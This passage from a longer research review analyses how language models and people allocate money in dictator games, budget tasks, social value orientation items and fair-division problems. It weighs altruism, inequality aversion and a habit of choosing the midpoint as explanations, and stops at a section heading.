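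### What kind of giver would produce GPT-4o's averages?

Altruism is the simplest explanation for GPT-4o's gifts, which averaged 38.6, 48.9 and 64.0 tokens at the three multipliers. The altruist from the first section, who maximizes the sum of the square roots of the two payoffs, would give 33.3, 50 and 66.7. With equal weights and a ρ of 0.43, the CES formula from the previous section predicts 37.2, 50 and 62.8, all within 1.4 tokens of GPT-4o's averages. This ρ is a little under halfway between giving a constant share (ρ = 0) and maximizing the total (ρ = 1).

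However, a mixture of usually giving the midpoint and sometimes maximizing the total fits about as well. Suppose a model gives 50 in three-quarters of its replies and maximizes the total in the rest. It would average 37.5 at a multiplier of 0.5 and 62.5 at a multiplier of 2. At a multiplier of 1, every gift produces the same total, so the model could average 50. If GPT-4o behaves this way, most of its replies would be 50 regardless of the multiplier.

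The altruist's individual replies would cluster around 37 and 63, while the mixture's would be at 0, 50 and 100. He and colleagues recorded the probabilities that could show which account is right, but published only the averages.

A third possibility combines altruism with some dislike of inequality. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formula that includes both. Leaving out a term that has no role in the dictator game, and writing s for the chooser's own payoff and o for the other player's, it is

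U = (1 − θ) · s + θ · o − λ · |s − o|.

The weight θ measures altruism and λ measures inequality aversion. The paper also assumes that a model picks better options more often, but not always.

In the dictator game with a pot of 100, giving another unit while the dictator is ahead raises U if θ + λ is greater than 1 / (1 + m). Once the dictator is behind, giving another unit widens the gap, so it raises U only if θ − λ is greater than 1 / (1 + m). The best gift is therefore nothing, the equal-payoff amount or everything, unless θ + λ or θ − λ exactly equals 1 / (1 + m).

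With θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the threshold at m = 0.5 is 0.67, which is above 0.6, so the best gift is zero. At m = 1 the threshold is 0.5, between 0.4 and 0.6, so the best gift is 50. At m = 2 the threshold is 0.33, below 0.4, so the best gift is 100. Random errors spread evenly over the range would average 50, so they would pull the gifts of zero and 100 towards the midpoint. A chooser that made such errors could produce averages much like GPT-4o's while disliking inequality to some degree. Dodivers and Rafai conclude that altruism explains GPT-4o's choices better than inequality aversion does, but their comparison does not rule out a smaller role for inequality aversion.

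Alternatively, GPT-4o may have worked out the equal split but reported the amount to keep instead of the amount to give. To equalize payoffs, a dictator keeps 33.3 tokens at a multiplier of 0.5, 50 at 1 and 66.7 at 2. The square-root altruist gives away exactly these amounts, so this mistake would make GPT-4o look like that altruist at every multiplier. The mistake is conceivable because GPT-4o had to answer at once, without any working. The study did not include the separate arithmetic question described in the previous section, which would help to detect it.

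The confusion could explain the averages only if it were systematic, and the data contain no specific evidence of it. Dodivers and Rafai also interpreted GPT-4o's behavior as altruistic in their own experiment. Altruism is therefore the best available explanation of how GPT-4o responded to the multiplier, although a habit of answering 50 may still explain many of its replies.

### The other models were too erratic to classify

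GPT-4o-mini gave fewer tokens at a multiplier of 2 than at 1, as an equalizer would, but it also gave fewer at 0.5, where an equalizer would give more. Its average was below both points in every game. The larger problem is that its generosity changed more with the size of the pot than with the multiplier:

| Share given at m = 1, in percent | Pot of 100 | Pot of 200 | Pot of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
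| GPT-4o | 48.9 | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.4 | 13.7 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.6 |

Changing the pot size moved the share GPT-4o-mini gave by 27 percentage points, while changing the multiplier moved it by less than 9. Changing almost any other detail of the question might have had an effect similar to the multiplier's.

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away all 100 tokens whether each token given was halved or doubled. When tokens were halved, the user kept nothing and the recipient got 50, so half of the money disappeared. In that case, a model aiming for the midpoint would have given 50, one equalizing payoffs would have given 66.7, and one maximizing the total would have given nothing. Caring only about the recipient would explain Gemini 1.5 Pro's gift, but not its choices with pots of 200 and 300, where it gave exactly half. Those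 choices look like ordinary even splits, which shows how little the standard game reveals.

Gemini 1.5 Flash came closest to maximizing the total, with an average gift of 86.8 at a multiplier of 2 and 17.6 at 0.5. But it gave nothing at a multiplier of 1, so it gave more when the recipient received half of each gift than when the recipient received all of it. It also gave nothing from a pot of 100 and exactly half from a pot of 200. Because its gifts varied so much, three multipliers are too few to tell a preference from noise.

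### People barely reacted, on average

People in the January 2025 sample gave 27.9, 27.3 and 28.9 tokens at multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2. A separate sample of 300 people, recruited in September 2025, gave less overall, but the multiplier affected their giving just as little. Both groups seem to give a constant share of the pot, a fifth to a quarter or slightly more.

Most of the models whose average gift hardly changes with the multiplier may not be giving a constant share, because opposite reactions can cancel out. Andreoni and Miller's experiment, for example, included 40 students who were perfectly selfish, 25 equalizers and 11 total-maximizers. Suppose those 76 had each had 100 tokens to divide. At a multiplier of 0.5, the equalizers would have given 66.7 each and the others nothing, for an average of 21.9. At a multiplier of 2, the equalizers would have given only 33.3 each, but the total-maximizers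 would have given everything, for an average of 25.4. The average would have hardly changed, although none of the 36 students who gave anything would have given a constant share.

In the actual experiment, people's average gift rose by 12 percentage points, from 20 to 32 percent of the tokens, when the multiplier rose ninefold. GPT-4o's average gift rose by 25 points when the multiplier rose only fourfold. On average, GPT-4o was more generous than these groups of people and much more responsive to how much good a gift would do. It behaved most like the 11 total-maximizers, though less strongly.

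In January 2025, 300 participants predicted how many tokens the AI would give, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of GPT-4o's average choice. They predicted 29.7, 31.7 and 32.6 tokens at the three multipliers, so they expected its giving to change with the multiplier almost as little as their own did. At a multiplier of 2, GPT-4o gave almost twice what they predicted.

Some people may also follow a rule about tokens and largely ignore what the tokens are worth. *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents* (2025) reports a modified dictator game with 116 participants and suggests that they favored sending none or half of their tokens whatever the payoffs were. The evidence is mixed, since gifts of one to six tokens were spread fairly evenly. If the tendency is real, a model could have learned a habit of halving from human choices, and a model whose giving doesn't change with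 the payoffs would then be imitating one human pattern and missing the others.

### Llama 3.1 and the direction of "generosity"

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal activity while it played. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024 that anyone can download. In the standard version, the prompt asks the model to divide $100 by choosing an integer x. The other player gets $x and the model keeps $100 − $x. Llama gave 46.4 percent on average. It gave an average of 49.1 percent when the prompt described it as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1 percent when the prompt described it as "selfish".

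The multiplied versions replace $x with $0.25x or $4x as "the amount given to the other player". Zhang and colleagues also tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. The equal-payoff point then covers almost the whole range:

| Multiplier | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval midpoint | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal-payoff point | 90.9 | 80 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 20 | 9.1 |

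This spread could make the design far more revealing than one with multipliers between 0.5 and 2, but the prompt's wording is a weakness. The instruction is still to divide $100, although a choice of 50 at a multiplier of 4 pays out $250 in total. The prompt doesn't state where the extra money comes from, so a model could reasonably misunderstand the task. The prompt by He and colleagues is clearer because it states that the other participant will receive two tokens for each token given.

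Zhang and colleagues show Llama's gifts without intervention at multipliers of 0.25 and 4 only as smoothed curves, and they don't state averages. Their numerical results and main conclusions are about what happened when they intervened.

The language model here processes a prompt in 32 layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few "features", which often correspond to recognizable concepts. Zhang and colleagues compared the features under the "generous" and "selfish" prompts and selected 2,048 that differed consistently across nine pairs of prompts. From these they kept one group of 327 features that were relatively more active in quick judgments, such as labeling the mood of a sentence, and another of 328 that were relatively more active in multi-step reasoning, such as solving math problems.

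To check that these features influence the gift, they ran the "generous" prompt but replaced the features' values with those from the "selfish" prompt. Replacing the reasoning-related group lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing the quick-judgment group lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing an equally large random set of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6.

Finally, they combined both groups into a steering vector, a list of numbers representing the difference between "selfish" and "generous" activity. They added this vector to the model's activity during a neutral prompt to make it more generous, or subtracted it to make it more selfish. In the standard game, adding the vector moved gifts towards an even split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero.

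An even split is again both the midpoint and the equal-payoff point, so this result can't show what the "generous" vector represents. The multiplied games can test whether it represents a push towards equal payoffs. If it does, steering with it should raise gifts below the equal-payoff point and lower gifts above it. Instead, generous steering raised gifts at multipliers of both 0.25 and 4, and Zhang and colleagues report similar results for the other four multipliers.

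At a multiplier of 10, giving more makes the payoffs more equal only if the model gave less than about $9 before steering. Llama gave $46.40 on average at a multiplier of 1, so its unsteered gifts would have had to fall below about $9 as the multiplier rose. If they stayed near half, steering Llama to be generous made the payoffs less equal at multipliers of 2, 4 and 10. "Give more" is therefore a more natural description of the vector than "make payoffs equal", though confirming this would require Llama's average gifts without steering at high multipliers.

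Llama's choices in the trust game support the same reading. In this game the model has $100 and decides how much to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. Llama sent $16.40 on average without steering, $43.20 with generous steering and $2.80 with selfish steering. If the other player returned nothing, sending $25 would leave both with $75. The average under generous steering was well above that, and would leave Llama with $56.80 and the other player with $129.60. But it was still below the midpoint of $50, so the vector may just as easily represent a pull towards half as a wish to benefit the other player. A model that expects money back also has a selfish reason to send more, so the trust game is weaker evidence than a multiplied dictator game with the same numbers would be.

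Zhang and colleagues' feature labels also mix up the middle of the range and the equal payoff. They used a hand-made dictionary to sort the features by the words each one makes the model more likely to produce. Its "fairness" list contains "equal" and "fair", but also "half", "middle" and "50". One feature they classified as fairness mainly promotes "intermediate" and "middle". A feature that responds to the middle of a range would therefore count as evidence of fairness. The "self-interested" list includes "zero", "bottom" and "low", which describe a place on a scale as much as a motive.

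The control task does not remove this problem, because its three arithmetic puzzles each have one correct answer and no allowed range with a middle. Steering hardly changed the model's answers to these puzzles, which shows only that the vector does not simply shift all numbers.

### The models of 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a dictator game with a multiplier for any model released in 2026. Several recent studies come close, including *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which gave reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, a dictator game with pots of 5 to 15 dollars. Each dollar given was worth one dollar to the recipient, so giving half the pot was always both the middle of the range and the choice that gave equal payoffs.

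*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* multiplies money in the trust game and in a public goods game, where four players contribute to a pool and share the multiplied total equally. In both games a player's payoff also depends on what others do, so a large transfer may reflect expectations about them as well as concern for them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* varies the returns and the players' starting earnings, also in social dilemmas where others' choices matter.

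The missing test of reasoning models could give different results, because He et al. and Zhang et al. both made their models answer immediately with a number. A reasoning model has time to calculate that a gift of 20 equalizes payoffs at a multiplier of 4. If earlier models missed the equal-payoff amount because they could not do the arithmetic on the spot, newer models should start to give that amount. But if GPT-4o gave more at a multiplier of 2 because the gift did more good, a newer model with the same preferences should still give more than the equal-payoff amount, even after calculating it.

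## What do models choose when the equal outcome sits at a different place in every task?

The evidence on how GPT-4o responds to the multiplier comes from three questions. A longer series of tasks can put the equal-payoff point in a different place each time, which makes it easier to tell whether a model is aiming for equality or following a fixed habit. Researchers have given models three kinds of these series: budgets with random exchange rates, a psychological test with nine options per item, and sets of indivisible goods. In the budget tasks, GPT-3.5 followed neither the midpoint nor equal payoffs. With the indivisible goods, GPT-4o rarely came up with the equal division itself but usually chose it from a list of options.

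### Twenty-five budgets at random exchange rates

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT at the time. In each round, the model divided 100 points between itself and a new anonymous partner. Each point was worth M dollars to the model if kept and N dollars to the partner if given away. The researchers drew M and N at random between 0.10 and 1, with at least one of them 0.50 or higher. They ran 100 conversations of 25 rounds each, and also gave the task to a representative sample of Americans.

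Each round is a dictator game with a multiplier of N/M, which can range from 0.1 to 10. The middle of the range is always 50 points, while the equal-payoff gift, 100 × M / (M + N), can be anywhere from about 9 to 91 points.

The researchers first asked practice questions. In one, each point was worth 80 cents to the model and 20 cents to the partner. In the reply they print, GPT-3.5 kept 80 points and gave 20, which would earn the model $64 and the partner $4. To equalize payoffs, it would have had to keep 20 points and give 80, for $16 each.

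To summarize the choices in the 25 rounds, Chen and colleagues fitted the CES formula described earlier, in which a very negative ρ means equalizing payoffs, a ρ near 0 means keeping a constant share and a ρ near 1 means maximizing the total. If α is the weight on the chooser's own payoff, the chooser keeps

100 · g / (g + (N/M)^r) points, where r = ρ / (1 − ρ) and g = [α / (1 − α)]^(1/(1 − ρ)).

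A model that always split the points evenly would have an α of 0.5 and a ρ of 0. GPT-3.5 had an α of 0.512 and a ρ of 0.520. The estimates for people were 0.735 and 0.330. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following gifts, in points out of 100:

| | N/M = 0.5 | N/M = 1 | N/M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval midpoint | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Equal-payoff point | 66.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5, fitted | 29.9 | 47.5 | 65.7 |
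| People, fitted | 13.4 | 17.9 | 23.5 |

GPT-3.5 gave more when points were worth more to the partner, so its gifts moved in the opposite direction from the equal-payoff point. The gifts also varied a lot, which is surprising because Dodivers and Rafai found that GPT-3.5 gave half regardless of the multiplier. Chen and colleagues stated a separate rate for each player and changed both rates in every round of the conversation, which may have made the rates more likely to affect the gifts. The fitted gifts are much closer to those GPT-4o gave in He and colleagues' experiment (38.6, 48.9 and 64.0 tokens).

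Averaging the human estimates again obscures large differences between people. When the researchers pooled everyone's choices, ρ was 0.330, which leans towards maximizing the total. When they estimated ρ for each person and averaged the results, it was −0.557, which leans towards equality. The standard deviation of ρ was 3.4 across people, compared with 0.05 across the 100 runs of GPT-3.5.

### Altruism, or a rule for dividing points?

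The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that GPT-3.5's gifts expressed any concern for the partner. Chen and colleagues also had the model divide 100 points between two risky investments, between money today and money in a month, and between meat and tomatoes. The exchange rates varied in the same way, and the estimates hardly changed:

| Points divided between | GPT-3.5: α | GPT-3.5: ρ | People: α | People: ρ |
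|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself and a partner | 0.512 | 0.520 | 0.735 | 0.330 |
| Two risky investments | 0.508 | 0.488 | 0.618 | 0.335 |
| Today and next month | 0.504 | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.981 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.491 | 0.583 | 0.386 |

People divided points quite differently depending on what the points bought, but GPT-3.5 divided them between itself and another person almost exactly as it did between meat and tomatoes.

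Dividing the points in proportion to the exchange rates would produce an α and a ρ of exactly 0.5 in every row. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, this rule puts 80 points on one side and 20 on the other, which is how GPT-3.5 answered the practice question about a partner. It did not always follow the rule exactly, since its printed replies at the same rates put 75 points on money today and 70 on meat. But the values the rule produces are close to all four estimates, and someone can follow it without caring who gets the money.

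GPT-4o may have followed the same rule in the experiment by He and colleagues. Dividing 100 tokens in proportion to their value produces gifts of 33.3, 50 and 66.7 at multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2. The square-root altruist would give the same amounts, so the two explanations fit GPT-4o's averages equally well. A researcher could test for the rule by giving a model the same budgets to divide between two goods for its own use. If the choices stay the same, as they nearly did for GPT-3.5, the gifts are poor evidence of altruism.

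### A perfect rationality score does not require attention to payoffs

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether one stable preference could explain all the choices in a run, as Andreoni and Miller had with their students. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious any contradictions between choices are, and equals 1 when there are none. A score of 0.95 means that one stable preference can explain the choices if we ignore alternatives that would have saved less than 5 percent of the points.

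When the model divided points with a partner, its average CCEI was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for people, and 81 of its 100 runs had no contradictions. The researchers took such scores as a sign of high economic rationality.

However, a model that always split the points 50:50 would score even higher, with a CCEI of exactly 1. An even split gives the largest product of the two payoffs at any exchange rate, just as it does at any multiplier, so all 25 choices would be consistent with maximizing that product.

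A model that always equalized payoffs would also score 1, because ranking the options by the smaller of the two payoffs explains all of its choices. The CCEI therefore can't distinguish a model that recalculates the equal-payoff point in every round from one that answers 50 regardless of the exchange rates.

The researchers' second check has the same weakness. They tested whether a player's dollars, relative to the other player's, fall as each of those dollars takes more points. A perfect result is a correlation of −1, and GPT-3.5 had −0.951 while people had −0.681. A habit of splitting the points 50:50 scores −1 without any reaction to the rates, because each player's dollars then depend only on that player's rate. An exact equalizer can't be scored, because the two payoffs are always the same and there is no correlation to measure.

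### Rewording the exchange rates

Chen and colleagues also reversed how they stated the rates. Instead of saying that 1 point returned 0.8 dollars, they said that 1.25 points returned 1 dollar. The possible payoffs were the same, apart from rounding, but GPT-3.5's average CCEI for dividing points with a partner fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88 percent of runs scored below 0.9. The researchers' comparison with random choices implies that a random chooser would average about 0.72, so GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. Across all four kinds of choice, the rewording lowered people's scores by about 0.03 and GPT-3.5's by about 0.15.

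The correlation also changed sign, from −0.951 to +0.267. Players now tended to get relatively more dollars when each dollar required more points.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on the midpoint because the task was unfamiliar and phrases like "50-50 split" are common in texts about dividing things. A pull towards the middle may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because a model that always split the points evenly would still have scored a perfect 1 and −1 under the new wording. A model that equalized payoffs would also have kept a CCEI of about 1, so GPT-3.5 did not switch to equal payoffs either.

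One possible cause is that GPT-3.5 sometimes treated the larger number as the better rate. If a dollar costs the model 1.25 points and the partner 5, this mistake would lead it to give the partner most of the points, even though they buy less there. It did not make this mistake every time. In a printed reply to a practice question with these rates, it kept all the points and correctly explained that its own points bought more.

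In a third version, GPT-3.5 chose from 11 options, each a pair of dollar amounts. The options ran in steps of 10 points from giving everything to keeping everything, so the sixth option split the points evenly. The average CCEI, which measures how consistent the choices were, was 0.871. GPT-3.5 picked the extreme options more often than when it could name any amount, and the researchers suspect that it tends to pick the first or last option in a list. The list therefore seems to have made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose the middle.

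*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, returned to the budget tasks with newer models and tested how much the format of an experiment affects the results. In the standard format, with one question at a time, the average CCEI for dividing points with a partner was 0.999 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.994 for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B, and 0.968 for Llama 3.1 8B. Averages in comparable studies of people run from 0.860 to 0.967. All four models look highly rational by this standard, but a program that always answered 50 would score higher than any of them.

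When Wang and colleagues put all 25 questions into one prompt, the scores of Llama and Qwen fell, while those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did not. Llama's and Qwen's scores also fell when the researchers replaced free answers with 21 options in steps of 5 points. A model that always split the budget in half would have scored the same after both changes, so these two small models were not simply doing that.

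### A test with the equal outcome at the edge

Psychologists often measure concern for others with the social value orientation slider, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced in 2011. Each of its six main items lists nine ways to allocate points to oneself and another person. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, print all the options, written here as (own points, other's points):

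| Item | First option | Fifth option | Ninth option | Smallest gap between the players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 50) | (75, 75) | (50, 100) | fifth |
| 2 | (85, 15) | (93, 33) | (100, 50) | ninth |
| 3 | (50, 100) | (68, 93) | (85, 85) | ninth |
| 4 | (50, 100) | (68, 58) | (85, 15) | fourth: (63, 68) |
| 5 | (85, 85) | (85, 50) | (85, 15) | first |
| 6 | (100, 50) | (93, 68) | (85, 85) | ninth |

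The option with exactly equal payoffs is in the middle of item 1 and at one end of items 3, 5 and 6. Items 2 and 4 have no exactly equal option. A model that tends to choose the middle of a list and a model that tends to choose equal payoffs should therefore make the same choice on item 1 and different choices on the rest.

Researchers usually reduce the six answers to one angle. They average the chooser's points and the other person's points across the items, subtract 50 from each average, and compute

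angle = arctan[(other's average − 50) / (own average − 50)].

Someone with an angle above 57.15 degrees counts as an altruist, between 22.45 and 57.15 degrees as cooperative (or prosocial), between −12.04 and 22.45 degrees as individualist, and below −12.04 degrees as competitive.

A model that always picks the fifth option gets 80.33 points on average and gives the other person 62.83, so its angle is arctan(12.83 / 30.33), or 22.9 degrees. That is half a degree above the cut-off, so the test would classify the model as prosocial even if it ignored the payoffs. If it picked the sixth option in item 5 and the fifth everywhere else, its angle would be 20.5 degrees and the test would classify it as individualist. Random answers would also average close to 23 degrees, because the fifth option in each item is close to the average of all nine.

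A model that always minimizes the gap between the players gets 82.17 points on average and gives the other person 74.67. Its angle is arctan(24.67 / 32.17), or 37.5 degrees.

But an angle near 37 degrees does not prove that a model dislikes inequality, because a model that maximizes the total payoff can get nearly the same angle. In items 3, 5 and 6, the equal option also has the largest total, and in item 2 the least unequal option does. A total-maximizer has to choose differently from an inequality-minimizer only in item 4, where it takes (50, 100). In item 1 all the totals are 150 or 151, so it has little reason to prefer any option. If it takes (100, 50) there, its angle is 37.1 degrees.

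The answers to individual items are far more useful than the angle, especially the answer to item 5. In that item, the chooser gets 85 points under every option, while the other person's payoff falls from 85 to 15. An equalizer, an altruist and a total-maximizer would all take the first option. A model with a midpoint habit would take the fifth, which gives the other person 35 fewer points and benefits nobody.

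Saponara and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and two sizes of Qwen3.5. All answered without reasoning first. The researchers calculated each model's angles from the probabilities it assigned to the nine options, and they report only the angles, not the choices in each item. The average angles were all between 8 and 37 degrees. This range includes the 22.9 degrees of a midpoint habit and nearly reaches the 37.5 degrees of an inequality minimizer, so we can't tell from it which of the two the models were closer to.

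To check for order effects, they reversed the list of options in every item, which leaves the fifth option in fifth place. The reversal should not change the angle of a model that always takes the middle option, which is 22.9 degrees, or the angle of a model that looks only at payoffs. But it lowered the angle on average, for example in Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano, and raised it in GPT-5.4. Neither a pure midpoint habit nor any fixed preference over payoffs can explain these shifts.

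A bias towards the start of the list could explain the more common pattern. Always taking the first option gives an angle of 30.5 degrees in the standard order and 14.7 degrees in the reversed order. GPT-5.4's rise would fit a bias towards the end of the list.

Saponara and colleagues also compared two prompts, one telling the model to choose as a participant and the other telling it to predict what a participant would prefer. With the options in the standard order, GPT-5.4 moved from a self-interested angle when choosing to a prosocial one when predicting. Most of the other models moved only a little.

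There is also little sign that a model's angle reflects a goal it pursues in other tasks. The eight models' angles were unrelated to how they played the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass the decision to the other player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used a larger battery of 15 tests, including slider items and allocation budgets, on Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Preferences estimated from the battery did not consistently predict what these models did in three social dilemmas.

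### When equality is hard to find

The options in all of these tasks lie along a line, so there is always a middle option. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, used a task that has no middle option. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to distribute whole goods fairly among people who valued them differently. The ten problems and the human answers came from a 2007 questionnaire study by Herreiner and Puppe. Each model answered each problem 100 times. In most of the problems, the model was an outside planner and received nothing itself.

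In one problem, three people value four goods as follows:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person B | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person C | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

If A gets good 4, B gets goods 1 and 2, and C gets good 3, all three receive a value of 45. Of the people who answered the questionnaire, 32.6 percent chose this allocation, more than chose any other. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 responses, and the other three models never did.

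GPT-4o (43 percent of responses) and Claude (57 percent) most often gave good 1 to A, goods 2 and 3 to B, and good 4 to C, for values of 48, 60 and 52. These are 3, 15 and 7 more than A, B and C get under the equal allocation. Choosing equality here therefore makes everyone worse off, which an equal split in the standard dictator game never does. A model could dislike inequality somewhat and still prefer the unequal allocation.

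The problem also differs from choosing a number between 0 and 100 because it requires a search. There are 81 ways to give four goods to three people, they have no natural order, and only one produces equal values. A model can equalize payoffs in the standard dictator game by halving the pot, but a model that fails to propose the equal allocation here may have been unable to find it.

Hosseini and Khanna provide good evidence that a large part of the problem was the models' ability to find the equal allocation. In another of the ten problems, with six goods, they told GPT-4o to aim for equality, and only 3 percent of its responses were perfectly equal. When they instead gave it four allocations for the same problem and asked for the fairest, it chose the equal one more than 80 percent of the time. The result was similar for the four-good problem above, and Claude also chose the equal allocation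 more than 80 percent of the time in both. A habit of taking the middle option can't explain these choices, because a list of four has no single middle option.

Even when choosing from a list of allocations, Llama chose the equal one in less than 1 percent of its responses across five such lists, and Gemini in less than 2 percent. Gemini usually chose the allocation with the largest total.

Two further lists left out the equal allocation and offered five unequal ones, numbered from the least to the most unequal. This put the outcome closest to equality at the edge, with a different allocation in the middle. The models chose them this often, in percent:

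| | List 1: least unequal | List 1: middle | List 1: most unequal | List 2: least unequal | List 2: middle | List 2: most unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 46 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 4 | 14 | 43 | 23 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 11 | 73 | 14 | 31 | 46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 64 | 28 |

In the first list, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72, and no model favored the middle option. In the second, the gap ranged only from 10 to 30, and the middle option became popular. That option gave the three people 30, 40 and 50, a total of 120, while the least unequal option gave them 35, 35 and 45, a total of 115. GPT-4o may have accepted a little more inequality for a larger total, or leaned towards the middle when the options were similar. The least unequal option was also number 1 in both lists, so a preference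 for the first option could have made models choose it more often.

Adding money to the problems made equality easier to reach, but most models still missed it. In one problem, the obvious way to hand out three goods gives the three people 45, 40 and 45, and the planner also has 5 units of money. Giving all 5 units to the second person leaves everyone with 45. People did this 55.1 percent of the time, GPT-4o 8 percent, Gemini 2 percent, and Claude and Llama never.

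Hosseini and Khanna also wrote problems in which all the recipients valued the goods identically, so that money could make up for a worse good. Every model except GPT-4o split the money equally, so the recipients with better goods ended up with more total value.

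## What happens when the allowed range is shifted, cut short or extended to taking?

In the budget and allocation tasks, the equal outcome moved while the range of answers stayed the same. An experimenter can instead change the range and keep the payoffs of every remaining option the same. Economists have done this with people since the 2000s, mostly by letting the dictator take money from the other player. Only one published experiment appears to have done it with language models making their own choices, and it changed the wording along with the range.

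### Letting people take

List ran four versions of the dictator game with undergraduates at the University of Maryland in 2005. In the baseline, each player received $5. The dictator received another $5 and could give any part of it to the other player in steps of 50 cents. The second version added a single option, taking $1 from the other player. The third let the dictator take up to $5. The fourth had the same range as the third, but both players first earned their money by working for 30 minutes on mail for a charity fund-raiser.

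If the dictator transfers x dollars, the dictator ends with 10 − x and the recipient with 5 + x. These amounts are equal at x = 2.50 in all four versions, while the midpoint drops from $2.50 to zero:

| Version | Range | Midpoint | Equal-payoff point | Dictators | Gave something | Median transfer | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 to 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 24 | 71% | 1.00 | 1.33 |
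| Take up to $1 | −1 to 5 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 46 | 35% | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Take up to $5 | −5 to 5 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 50 | 10% | −4.50 | −2.48 |
| Take up to $5, earned money | −5 to 5 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 47 | 6% | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The dictators followed neither the equal-payoff point nor the midpoint. Transfers fell when the midpoint fell, as a midpoint habit predicts, but by more than the midpoint did. The $1 taking option lowered the midpoint by $0.50 and the average transfer by $1. The $5 option lowered the midpoint by $2.50 and the average transfer by $3.81. The median dictator with the $5 option took $4.50, so choices did not gather around the new midpoint.

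When the players had earned their money, 66 percent of dictators transferred nothing. Zero is the midpoint of that range, but it also leaves everyone's money alone, so a range symmetric around zero introduces a new confound. The midpoint can't explain the difference between this version and the third, which had the same midpoint but where the averages imply that at most 36 percent chose zero. The version with the $1 option avoids the confound because its midpoint is $2, and the median dictator there transferred nothing.

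That version also allows the consistency test described earlier. Dictators who care only about payoffs should either keep their choice or switch to the new option, so the share who transfer exactly nothing should not rise. The averages imply that about 10 of the 46 dictators took the dollar, which would mean that about 44 percent transferred nothing, up from 29 percent in the baseline. The baseline had only 24 people, so this rise could be chance. The fall in the share of givers from 71 to 35 percent was statistically significant, and inequality aversion cannot explain it. Someone who would rather give a dollar than nothing because the other player has less should like taking a dollar even less.

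Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that letting people take could reverse their generosity. In the treatment most similar to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. The midpoint of that range is a gift of 2.5 units, so dictators who habitually chose the midpoint would still have given. *The power of moral words* (2019) lists two more studies, both from 2013, in which a taking option reduced giving.

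### Why an extra option changes the gift

List suggests that people infer from the range which social norm applies. In the standard game, an experimenter hands someone money and asks whether they would like to share it, so giving nothing is the most selfish choice available. Once taking is possible, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice, and a dictator can make it without looking entirely selfish.

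Bardsley favors the explanation that gifts are partly an artifact of the experiment, because participants work out from the instructions what the experimenter expects. He also considers the alternative that people value an option differently depending on what else is on offer, as in the theory of moral reference points from Cox and colleagues described earlier. For example, leaving the recipient with $5 is the worst a dictator can do in List's baseline, but it is generous when the dictator could leave them nothing. A taking option might also suggest to dictators that the whole sum is rightfully theirs.

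In every version of List's game, many dictators stopped short of the most selfish choice, so the results don't show that people are simply selfish when the rules let them be. Nearly twice as many dictators took $5 when that was the limit as took $1 when the limit was $1, which would make sense if some people feel that taking is wrong but will do it for $5 and not for $1. In later experiments, economists kept the possible final payoffs the same and varied how much the dictator had to take to reach them. Recipients tended to earn more when the dictator had to take more, so people seem to find taking a dollar worse than failing to give one.

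Adding a taking option is a poor way to detect a midpoint habit because it both moves the midpoint and introduces a different kind of act, with its own moral weight. A cap or a floor on gifts would move the midpoint without introducing a new kind of act.

### A cap that puts equality at the top

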